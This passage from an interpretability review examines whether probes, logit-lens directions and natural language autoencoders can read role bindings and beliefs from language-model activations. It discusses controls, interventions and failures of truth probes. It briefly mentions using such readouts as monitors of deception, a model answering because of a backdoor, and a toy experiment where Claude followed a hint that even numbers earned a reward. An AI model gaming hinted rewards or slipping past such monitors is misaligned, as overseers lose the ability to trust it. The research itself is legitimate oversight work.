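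Having only three pairs may explain the low scores, though nobody has tested this. At the end of a sentence, nothing marks which of the two people is the target. Suppose the activation there records whether the person with more authority acted, and the target is the one with more authority in two of the pairs but not in the third. A probe trained on the two consistent pairs gets the third backwards and scores close to 0. In each of the other two splits, the probe trains on one consistent pair and the reversed one, so it gets conflicting labels and scores about 0.5 on the remaining pair. The average is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.33, not far from the reported 0.281 to 0.320. Separate scores for each pair would show whether this explanation is right.

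Some directions in these models do reverse. In texts with two facts, Zhou measured how the activation changes when the question switches from one person to the other. Using new names left the direction of this change intact, but swapping the order of the facts largely reversed it, with cosines between −0.82 and −0.93. A probe trained on only one order would get most answers wrong in the other. Dawlah and colleagues balanced the order, so order alone can't explain their result, but some other property of their sentences could have a similar effect.

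The last column is a fairer test of a general code for roles, since at the target's own token it is clear whose role the probe should read. The scores are only 0.594 to 0.644, but a perfect score was impossible. When the target comes first, like the doctor in "The doctor treated the lawyer", the model has not yet read the verb, so the activation can't contain the role. If this holds for all the constructions, a probe can only guess in half of the sentences, and the best possible score is about 0.75.

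The 16 random directions in Qwen scored 0.713, close to that limit, while the whole activation scored only 0.594. The random directions can't contain more information than the activation they come from. The probe on the whole activation had thousands of numbers to work with, and it probably fitted details of the training words that did not carry over to new ones. This makes the case for a general role code somewhat stronger than the scores for the whole activation suggest. But when the target comes second, the word "by" often reveals its role, as in "treated by the doctor", so the probe may have learned to detect "by" rather than an agent.

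### Pushing the roles around

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles. For each person, they found a direction that makes the model more likely to name that person as the agent, and they pushed the activation at the person's token along it. This could make the model output "doctor" more often regardless of the sentence, so they needed a measure that distinguishes this effect from a change in binding.

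They used log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "doctor" to that of "lawyer". In the family above, this averages about 8.6 when the doctor is the agent and −1.7 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of about 10. A push that only favors the word "doctor" raises both numbers and leaves the gap unchanged. A push that makes the doctor the agent should greatly raise the log-odds in sentences where the doctor was the patient, but have little effect where the doctor was already the agent, so the gap should shrink. A push towards the patient role should also shrink the gap, by lowering the log-odds where the doctor was the agent.

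In Gemma-3-12B, the pushes moved the log-odds by 0.94 in one direction and 0.99 in the other, while a random push moved them by 0.01. The gap hardly changed, and no more than when the researchers used the direction for someone not in the sentence, such as a chef. They found the same in Gemma-3-27B-IT, even with a push four times as strong as the weakest one. In Qwen, the pushes did not steer the answers in the intended directions. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that these directions affect a model's answers about roles but not the bindings it uses.

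This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because their check on the editing method failed. Swapping the lens directions for two people should have raised the other person's probability by at least 0.05, but the largest increase in any of the three models was 0.0048. As they acknowledge, the edits may have been too weak to affect the binding. They changed one layer at a time, at one token, whereas Gurnee and colleagues swapped "soccer" for "rugby" at every token. A shift of about 1 is also small compared with a gap of 10. Dawlah and colleagues propose copying in the activation from the sentence with the roles reversed, which would be a better control. If even that failed to change the answer, they would know they were editing the wrong place.

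Deleting J-space content had a clearer effect, at least in Gemma-3-27B-IT. Removing the ten most active lens directions at the person's token lowered accuracy on questions about roles from 0.990 to 0.740. Accuracy was still 0.920 on a control task that asked which of the two people matched a professional description. Removing ten random directions did almost no damage specific to binding. Three versions of the lens, including the R-lens, gave similar results. Removing the directions at the end of the sentence had no effect.

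Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the other two models showed no damage specific to binding. That is reasonable for Qwen, where accuracy fell only from 0.790 to 0.768. In Gemma-3-12B, however, removing the directions at the person's token cut accuracy on roles from 0.883 to 0.736. Accuracy on the control task also fell, so the comparison can't show whether the damage was specific to binding, and the result is better described as inconclusive than negative.

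Removing the J-space component damages binding even though a probe can barely find the role in it. The component may contain information the model uses to form the binding, rather than the binding itself. At tokens after "The doctor", the model needs some way to find the doctor again. If a tag in the component serves this purpose, deleting it would lead to wrong answers about roles even though the tag doesn't encode roles.

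The practical result is the same for a monitor that has to tell who is deceiving whom, because the lens would list much the same words whether A deceives B or B deceives A. A probe on the whole activation might tell the two cases apart, but the evidence is strong only when the probe was trained on the same pair of words it is tested on.

### Do descriptions in sentences keep the roles straight?

Unlike the lens, a natural language autoencoder could in principle show who did what to whom, because its descriptions have subjects and objects. But for the same reason, it can't easily leave those roles open. An ordinary sentence about deception has to name someone as the deceiver, whether or not the activation specifies who it is.

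Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both halves of the autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the half that writes the descriptions when the other half can accurately rebuild the activation from them. They measure error as the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The finished autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

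This penalizes the describer only slightly for getting roles wrong. If the assignment of roles accounts for 1% of the variance, leaving the roles out raises the unexplained variance by one percentage point. Reversing them raises it by four, because the error is twice as large and the measure squares it. Both increases are small compared with the 20% to 40% that the autoencoders miss anyway.

In a toy setting, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a clue that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They then edited the autoencoder's description to say that even numbers were penalized, turned the edit into a change in activation, and applied it. The model chose odd numbers much more often, although the edit had not inserted the word "odd". This is encouraging about propositions, because the description had captured something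 about what the rewards depended on. But the edit replaced one concept with another, so it doesn't test roles, which would require keeping the concepts the same.

Their study of false claims is less encouraging, because claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and who did what to whom is a detail. They recommend trusting a detail more when it recurs in the descriptions of several tokens.

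*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) comes closest to the test that roles require. For each of 96 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and several false ones that changed one or two claims. A second model then had to pick out the true account using only the autoencoder's description of an activation. On a scale where 0% means the description helped no more than one from a different conversation and 100% means a perfect ranking, the second model scored 12% with descriptions of activations from Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% with those from Gemma-3-12B. It scored 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from.

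The false accounts included content that was not in the conversation. A false account that only reversed the roles would probably be harder to reject, because everything it mentioned would be in the conversation. The descriptions may not be the only problem, though. A linear probe on the same activations also had trouble separating true accounts from false ones, so a single activation may not have contained all the details, or may have contained them in a form that a general-purpose probe could not find.

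Another of Denamganaï's tests concerned whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. The activation contained this information, since a linear probe could detect it, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and their readers recovered at most 8% on the same kind of scale. If descriptions can omit something that a probe finds easily, they may also omit or garble a role that a probe reads at 0.98.

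A high reconstruction score would not reveal such a problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly. Suppose the describer always made the patient the subject, and the other half of the autoencoder had learned to read it that way. The reconstruction could be perfect even though every human reader would get the roles backwards. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can detect a private convention like this, and found signs of private conventions in one of two autoencoders, though these conventions did not explain the poor results. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise questions what one score for a whole description can show about the individual claims in it.

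Newer versions may do better. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) let the describer use several layers and token positions, and their extensions reduced false claims. Using several positions could help with roles in particular, since the information may be at the person's token, at the end of the sentence, or divided between them. They also found that very long training can make the descriptions worse for some kinds of audit.

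Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a different kind of structure. They built activations by adding and subtracting words, as in an analogy, and found that the descriptions mostly named the result and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. This suggests that the descriptions convey the result of a combination better than how its parts fit together, though subtracting a word is not much like assigning a role.

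Dawlah and colleagues suggest running natural language autoencoders on their own task with Gemma-3-27B-IT. One could give the describer the activation at the end of each sentence and count how often the description names the right agent. "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" would be especially useful, because a describer that relied on what doctors usually do would name the wrong agent.

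## Does a successful probe show what the model uses?

Dawlah and colleagues could use a probe to read a person's role from an activation almost perfectly on familiar pairs, but they could not change the role by editing activations. Being able to read a binding does not imply being able to change it, and neither shows what the model does without intervention. A report that a probe has found a binding could mean any of the claims in the table, which are listed from weakest to strongest.

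| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations contain the binding in a form a probe can decode | The probe works on new texts and does better than probes that have no binding to read |
| Changing what the probe reads changes the model's behaviour | The answer changes in the predicted way, and similar changes elsewhere have no such effect |
| The model uses this information in this way in ordinary runs | The altered run reaches its answer through the same later steps as an unaltered one |

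*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats confusing these claims as a distinct type of error. Its example is a researcher who measures whether a concept is linearly decodable and then reports that the network computes it.

### What the probe learned for itself

A probe's accuracy depends partly on what it has memorized from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an older language model. In the real task, the right label depends on the sentence, since "run" can be a verb or a noun. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and kept it the same in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these random labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the probe's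 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a gap (or "selectivity") of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe, with an extra layer of 1,000 units, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could learn almost any labelling, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

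Probes that compare two words, as a binding probe must, did worse. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, which multiplies the two words' activations through a matrix of fitted weights, scored 89.0% on the real links and 82.4% on arbitrary ones. A probe with an extra layer did slightly better on the arbitrary links than on the real ones. The similarity formula of Feng and colleagues is also bilinear, but they did not fit its matrix to labelled pairs, so it was less able to memorize them.

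*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind selectivity, that activations cannot encode random labels. The paper's own probe got 74% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of those tested, although another test suggested the opposite. An activation that identifies a word contains everything needed to look up that word's label. Low selectivity is therefore best treated as a warning that, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it, one can't tell whether the probe used spurious features.

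Word order is the most worrying spurious feature for binding probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a control that could be adapted to it. Its probes predicted whether transplanting an activation from one step of a model's written reasoning would succeed. Transplants from early steps succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the step. One control therefore shuffled the true labels among activations from the same step. The real probes scored higher than this control by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. For binding, one could group texts by the order of their names and countries and shuffle the correct pairings within each group. If every text in a group has the same pairing, shuffling changes nothing, and the texts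 cannot be used to distinguish binding from word order.

### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and, because of a statistical mistake, found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has similar problems. In one of its examples, a simple probe could detect the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a transformer with random weights. Random weights scramble the information about words without destroying it, so a probe can still learn which words go with praise. A probe on a trained network therefore has to outperform the same probe on an untrained one. Resetting only some layers, or using a partly trained copy, gives a more specific comparison.

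*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), which probes language models for geometric constraints in drawings, adds a baseline that uses only the input, without the network. This baseline would be very hard to beat for binding. In texts like "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", a one-line program that pairs each country with the name before it is always right, so even a perfect probe may add nothing to what the program does.

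Testing a probe on words left out of its training shows whether it has only memorized labels. Li and Webb, for example, calculated their tag vectors from half of the entities and used them to change the model's answers about the other half. A probe that reads a subspace should also be compared with random subspaces of the same size, because a larger subspace captures more information of every kind. When Feng and colleagues swapped the contents of random subspaces between two names, small subspaces did not change the binding, and those large enough to move the binding also moved the names.

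### From reading to changing

One way to test whether a model's performance depends on the feature a probe reads is to remove that feature. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the original version of this test, in which Elazar and colleagues used a linear probe to find a feature's direction, removed that direction, and measured how much the model's performance fell.

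The features most aligned with a probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour, even when the probe is good. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found this in *Decodability is Not Causality* by breaking a true-or-false probe down into the features it relied on and deleting different sets of them. They also found that they could not tell from the probe's weights alone which features drove the behaviour.

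If deleting the information a probe reads doesn't change the model's answers, the model may still normally use that information, because another mechanism can compensate for the loss. This is especially likely with binding, since models can find the same answer by position, name or pointer. Deleting the positional information might leave every answer unchanged in a model that normally relies on it.

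Some subspaces also let researchers change a binding but not read it reliably. Feng and colleagues compared their method with distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace whose contents can be swapped between runs to change the output as intended. The subspace it found could swap the countries of two people, such as Alice and Bob. But when they used 50 of its dimensions in their probe, the Jaccard index on template texts was 0.35, close to the 0.33 for random directions. A swap only requires the subspace to contain what distinguishes Alice from Bob, while the probe also needs Alice's activation to resemble the one for her country, Laos.

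### Waking a dormant pathway

A successful swap can also be misleading about the model's ordinary workings. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a tiny network that copies a number x from input to output. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit = x

Only the third unit affects the output in ordinary runs. The first contains x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0 in ordinary runs.

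Suppose a researcher uses the direction that mixes the first two units equally to transplant the value 5 into a run where x is 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the researcher had found where the network stores x. This happens because the first unit varies with x, and the transplant carries that variation into the second unit, which affects the output. In an ordinary run, the second unit stays at 0 and neither unit contributes to the output.

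This direction would also pass the decoding and deletion tests. A probe that adds the first two units reads x perfectly. Deleting the direction changes the units to (0.5, −0.5, 1), which makes the output 0, so the direction seems necessary. Decoding, swapping and deleting would therefore all suggest that the network uses this direction, even though it doesn't.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to somebody, the model should predict "Mary". They searched the residual stream and the hidden units of one feed-forward layer for a direction that encodes which name came first. Earlier work suggested that this feed-forward layer had little to do with the task. The table shows how much the model's preference for the right name fell, on average, after a transplant. A fall of more than 100% means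 the preference reversed.

| What they transplanted | Feed-forward part | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward part, most of the effect came from a component that cannot affect the output on its own. Transplanting everything at that location should have moved the information if it were there, but it slightly strengthened the right answer instead. In the residual stream, all three transplants worked. Makelov and colleagues recommend intervening there because every update at a token has to pass through it.

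Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test. In the toy network, even the direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and transplanting 5 along that alone gives an output of only 1.8. The test would therefore classify the one direction everybody agrees is genuine as an illusion. They also note that the transplant in GPT-2's feed-forward part changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They regard the supposed illusions as simply features of distributed representations.

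The toy calculation shows that the test can reject a genuine direction. The low success rate is less decisive, because Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may each supply part of an answer. The reply also doesn't explain why transplanting the whole activation failed. Two genuine signals could be cancelling each other out. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely, partly because they found such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Whoever is right about GPT-2, a successful transplant doesn't settle the last claim in the first table.

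### How worried should binding researchers be?

Feng and Steinhardt's tag swaps are less exposed to this problem than the feed-forward experiment. The swaps act on the residual stream and reverse nearly every answer. They also use average differences between activations, rather than directions that an algorithm chose for their effect on the output.

Even so, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, repeated this kind of intervention and found that it produced activations outside the natural range. They stress that this doesn't make the conclusions wrong. An unnatural activation is harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part, but it may activate a pathway that ordinary texts never reach.

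In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether these cases could be told apart. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. Two common measures of how unnatural the altered activation was did not help, and on one task they did worse than chance. A better method was to limit the later units to their ranges in ordinary runs with the same answer and measure how much of the model's preference disappeared. This worked well when individual units left their normal range but was unreliable when only the combination of units was abnormal.

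Searching for a direction made the problem much worse. On a pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed individual units out of range, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes relied mainly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, by contrast, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of using an abnormal pathway. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, at about 30% on one task, but only after Liu and Chen had barred the search from the directions most likely to be genuine.

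The directions in Feng and colleagues' probe are an intermediate case, because the researchers calculated them after erasing the binding. Ordinary texts may never produce such a state, so the directions describe how the model responds in unusual circumstances. They also work on unaltered texts, which is reassuring but, as the toy network shows, not conclusive. One could check them by swapping the tags so that Alice appears to live in Peru, then keeping the activations of later units within the ranges they take in texts where she does live there. If the model still answers "Peru", the swap probably worked through the model's normal computation.

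Blocking attention between tokens gives evidence about how information reaches the answer, without pushing activations in a chosen direction. *Mixing Mechanisms* blocked attention from the last token to the entity named in the question, and accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. Also blocking attention to the token after that entity lowered accuracy to 6%. The binding information evidently reaches the answer through those two tokens.

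### Does the probe read the proposition or compute it?

Even if a probe passes every test so far, no activation contains LivesIn(Alice, Laos) if the model uses binding IDs. The activations at two separate words only carry matching tags, and the probe compares these tags and supplies the relation. It seems that the probe has computed the proposition, and that the proposition first exists as a unit in the probe's output.

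The printed sentence also contains enough information to derive the proposition. A grammar program could extract LivesIn(Alice, Laos) from it, but nobody would conclude that the page represents where Alice lives. Similarly, if a text gave Alice's height in feet and Bob's in centimetres, a complex enough probe could convert the units and output TallerThan(Alice, Bob), even if the model never compared the heights.

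The best reply is that the model performs the same comparison itself. When someone asks where Alice lives, attention matches her tag with the country's, using the same kind of multiplication and addition as the similarity formula. Feng and colleagues also derived the comparison's directions from changes in the model's answers. A grammar program has no such connection to the paper, and the height probe would have one to the model only if the model also compared heights.

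This reply justifies calling the tags a stored binding, but not treating the probe's output as a copy of something in the model. Feng and colleagues changed the comparison they had derived, for example by using the names' directions for the countries too. In texts about three people, their formula also had trouble separating people whom the model could tell apart.

The probe may also make the match earlier than the model does. The probe makes it as soon as it has the activations for the passage, whereas the model may not make it until someone asks. Before then, the probe's output is best described as a prediction that the model would retrieve Laos if it needed to know where Alice lives. That prediction is still useful to a monitor, and it can be tested. Claiming that the model already represents the whole proposition would require evidence of a state that combines its parts, such as the directly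 bound letters and options that Feng and Steinhardt found in one task.

### A binding that only the probe uses

The reply fails if the probe's comparison isn't the model's. Imagine a model whose activations record each word's position in the text, but which has no tags and answers every question with the last country mentioned. A flexible probe trained on sentences like "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." could learn that a country comes three places after its resident and score each pair by

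score = −(country's position − name's position − 3)²

If the full stop counts as a word, Alice is at position 1, Laos at 4, Bob at 6 and Peru at 9. The second text in the table is "Laos is home to Alice. Peru is home to Bob."

| Text and country | Score with Alice | Score with Bob | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text, Laos | 0 | −25 | Alice |
| First text, Peru | −25 | 0 | Bob |
| Second text, Laos | −49 | −169 | Alice |
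| Second text, Peru | −1 | −49 | Alice |

The probe is perfect on any number of texts like the first, including texts with new names. Judging by its answers, the model has no bindings and places everyone in Peru. The probe computes the bindings from word order. The second text shows this, because there the probe assigns both countries to Alice. An intervention would show it too, because swapping the position information at the two names would reverse the probe's output on the first text without changing the model's answers.

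### What should a binding probe have to pass?

The test texts should include pairs with the same names and countries in the same order but opposite bindings. One text might say "Alice and Bob moved abroad, the former to Laos and the latter to Peru," and the other "Alice and Bob moved abroad, the latter to Laos and the former to Peru." A probe that relies on order must get one of them wrong. Feng and colleagues' probe had trouble with texts of this kind. When tested on these texts with words that were not used to build it, the probe should also beat an untrained network, a program that sees only the text, and random subspaces of equal size.

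The probe's output should also change when the model's binding changes. Swapping the contents of the subspace that the probe reads should reverse the model's answers without changing which people and countries the model represents as mentioned in the text. The researchers should then alter the binding without using the probe's directions, for instance by copying in whole activations from a text with the opposite binding, and check that the probe's output changes to match. Limiting later units to their normal ranges, and blocking the attention that normally carries the binding, would help show whether the altered runs use the same pathway as unaltered ones.

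Researchers should also test the probe on mistakes the model makes without being provoked. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A probe that always reports what the text says agrees with the model 90 times. Another probe might predict eight of the model's ten mistakes but misread eight of the other texts, so it also agrees 90 times. Only the second probe gives any sign of reading what causes the model's mistakes, so researchers should report agreement on the mistakes separately.

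A probe that reads out the correct binding when the model answers wrongly may still be accurate, because a model can represent the right binding and still give the wrong answer. Swapping the binding in only those cases would help show whether it affects the answer. If the answer changes, the binding was affecting it, and later processing in the model probably introduced the error. If the answer stays the same, the model probably reached it using information that the probe doesn't read.

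## When would a decoded proposition be a belief?

A language model can represent that a text says Alice lives in Laos without accepting that she lives there. The text might be a novel, or a letter from someone who is often wrong. The causal tests for binding probes don't show whether the model accepts the claim, because even a model that only reports what a text says has to use the binding between Alice and Laos.

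The sentences in the table all pair Alice with Laos but call for different attitudes. The last column gives the output of Feng and colleagues' lookup algorithm, assuming its probes detect the names and countries as usual.

| Text | What a belief readout should return | What the lookup returns |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose Alice lives in Laos. | The model supposes LivesIn(Alice, Laos), but has no new belief about where she lives | LivesIn(Alice, Laos) |
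| Bob says Alice lives in Laos. | The model believes that Bob says so, and gives LivesIn(Alice, Laos) a probability that depends on how reliable Bob is | LivesIn(Alice, Laos), or LivesIn(Bob, Laos) if "Laos" is closer to "Bob" in the binding subspace |
| Alice does not live in Laos. | The model rejects LivesIn(Alice, Laos) | LivesIn(Alice, Laos) |

Feng and colleagues describe their probes' output as the model's beliefs about a passage. But the passages contain only plain assertions, so they can't be used to distinguish what the model accepts from what it has merely read.

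A better binding subspace would not solve this problem. Compare "Alice lives in Laos, as her passport shows" with "Alice lives in Laos, or so the forged letter claims". The activations at "Alice" and "Laos" are identical because the sentences differ only after those tokens. A probe that compares only those two tokens therefore gives the same output for both sentences. If the model judges the claim, it must either store the result at a later token or compute it only when asked.

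### Does belief talk apply to language models?

Some researchers think there is nothing for a belief readout to find. Murray Shanahan, for example, has argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to reach it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and people track the truth, at least sometimes, as a by-product. Learning to predict text could likewise lead a model to track the truth.

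Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show one way this could happen. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network memorized individual facts within a few steps. Over a longer period, it learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which improved its predictions of what came next. So training a network only to predict text can favor tracking truth. This mechanism would not help with Alice, though, because the model has no memorized facts about her to compare with the text.

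Herrmann and Levinstein reply only to the argument from prediction and set aside the worry that a model's words have no connection to the things they refer to. They also accept that language models may turn out to have no belief-like representations, and they think describing the models as having beliefs would then not be very useful.

Chalmers sets a weaker requirement with generalized attitudes, which don't require a mind. He suspects that disputes over which of several similar notions is really belief are partly verbal. But a readout still has to distinguish one generalized attitude from another. Chalmers counts supposition as a separate attitude. For example, someone might suppose that it is raining in order to conclude that the match will be cancelled if it is.

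Information and use, which Chalmers treats as the two main sources of content, can help establish that a state is about Alice living in Laos. The model's attitude towards that proposition depends on how it uses the state. After "Suppose Alice lives in Laos", the model should rely on that assumption for the rest of the exercise and then drop it. Chalmers notes that existing probes apply to belief-like attitudes and don't obviously extend to others.

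A simpler approach is to define belief by behaviour. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures a model's beliefs by its answers to questions and the actions it chooses, such as calls to software tools. This definition is easy to apply, but it counts a model that answers "Peru" because of a backdoor as having a stated belief in Peru, whatever its activations contain. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because the usual behavioural methods don't carry over. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting the person pick one and paying them a dollar if it happens. A language model can't collect the dollar, and it isn't clear that it has any preference for money.

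### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way for the model to tag a sentence as true or false and use the tag in producing its output. They acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require such a tag. They propose four criteria (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

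*Accuracy* means the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one must start by assuming the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. If true beliefs didn't help explain a model's success, there would be little point in attributing beliefs to it.

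Binding probes are hard to assess on this criterion, because Alice is invented and there is no fact about where she lives. Feng and colleagues can check the probes' output only against the passage. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that on any usable dataset, other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. With invented people, that property is being stated in the passage. A passage that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome would separate what is stated from what is true. A binding probe should pair the tower with Rome, while a belief readout should still return Paris, unless the passage had changed the model's belief.

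*Coherence* requires consistent results for related sentences. If a readout reports the belief that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also report that the dog is to the left of the cup, and it should handle "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Feng and colleagues' probes partly meet this requirement, since they work to some extent on stories and Spanish translations, but they cannot represent logical connectives. For "Alice lives in Laos or Peru", the lookup would presumably return LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Alice, Peru), as it would if she lived in both countries.

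One can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent believer would not be confident both that the number is even and that it is odd. But many things other than belief are coherent. If Bob never contradicts himself, a probe that tracked "true according to Bob" would pass every consistency test, yet it would misreport the model's beliefs wherever they differed from Bob's claims.

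*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works across subjects. Binding probes do better here, because Feng and colleagues calculated the probes' directions from names and countries and then also used them for foods and occupations. This is evidence that the model binds different kinds of things in a similar way, but not that it has a uniform way of marking what it accepts. Herrmann and Levinstein propose this criterion partly for practical reasons. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, it could still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not train a probe on familiar subjects and use it where they don't know the answers.

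*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation in a way appropriate for belief. Swapping binding tags changes a model's answers, but this doesn't establish that kind of use, because suppositions guide answers too. If someone writes "Suppose Alice lives in Laos" and asks for the capital of her country, the model should answer "Vientiane", and swapping the tags should change that answer just as it would after a plain assertion.

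Herrmann and Levinstein's own example comes closer to testing belief. A model learns that it is raining and must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now chooses the newspaper, the representation was guiding its decision even though nobody had asked it whether umbrellas keep people dry. For Alice, one could ask the model to address a parcel to her. It should write "Laos" if the text has asserted that she lives there, but not if the text supposed it for an exercise that is now over.

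Belief and supposition should also respond differently to new evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to add a criterion about changes over time, but *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) makes such changes central. The same estimate can rest on very different amounts of evidence. For example, someone who has seen 48 heads in 64 coin tosses and someone who has seen 3 in 4 both estimate the chance of heads at 75%. If the next 16 tosses are all tails, the overall proportion of heads falls to 60% for the first person and 15% for the second.

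The paper compares models that have read 64 observations one by one with models that have read only a summary of the counts. An ideal observer would treat these as the same evidence. In five of the six models run locally, the same 16 new observations changed matched estimates by different amounts depending on the form of the earlier evidence. The amounts differed by factors of 1.6 to 2.5, and the form that produced the larger change varied. A probe that reads a model's current estimate would miss this difference. News that Alice has just signed a lease in Peru should weaken a belief that she lives in Laos, but not a supposition that she does, because the purpose of supposing something is to hold it fixed.

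### Truth probes and the word "not"

Truth probes are meant to measure whether a model accepts a proposition, which binding probes do not measure. Researchers label statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true or false, then train a probe to predict the label from the activation at the end of the statement. The probe outputs one score for the whole statement. The score doesn't show who or what the statement is about, so it is useful only to someone who already has the text.

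A high score on "Alice does not live in Laos" would mean that the model accepts the denial. A high score on "Bob says Alice lives in Laos" would mean only that the model accepts that Bob says so. "Suppose Alice lives in Laos" is not a statement, so its score has no clear meaning. One could append "Alice lives in Laos" to each text and score that sentence instead, but the model might treat the added sentence as evidence that she lives there.

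Early truth probes had trouble even with negation. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that classified statements as true or false with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein report that when they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had trained on some other negations.

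Another early method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. If the probe gives them probabilities p and q, training minimizes

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. A probe that detects truth can make both terms zero, but so can one that detects any other property that "not" reverses, such as agreeing with Bob. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method also gave unstable results when they rephrased sentences with negations.

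In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest how a probe can fail on negations even when the model represents truth. A model might represent both whether a statement is true and how closely its terms are associated, as Beijing and China are. In the made-up activations below, the first number represents truth and the second represents association, which is three times as strong.

| Statement | Activation | Score from a probe trained on the first two rows |
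|---|---|---|
| Beijing is in China. (true) | (1, 3) | 10 |
| Beijing is in Peru. (false) | (−1, −3) | −10 |
| Beijing is not in China. (false) | (−1, 3) | 8 |
| Beijing is not in Peru. (true) | (1, −3) | −8 |

The probe's direction is (1, 3), half the difference between the activations for the true and false statements in the first two rows. It classifies both statements correctly and both negations incorrectly, because it relies mostly on association. If researchers train it on all four rows, the average true activation is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0). Association cancels out, so the probe classifies all four statements correctly.

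Marks and Tegmark found patterns like this in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true statements about cities separated from false ones along one direction, and the negations of those statements separated along the opposite direction. The two directions were roughly at right angles in later layers and eventually lined up. Larger models also seemed to have a more general representation. True and false "larger than" statements about numbers separated in the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements in the 13B model, but in the same direction in the 70B model. Probes trained on statements together with their opposites were generally more accurate on other subjects.

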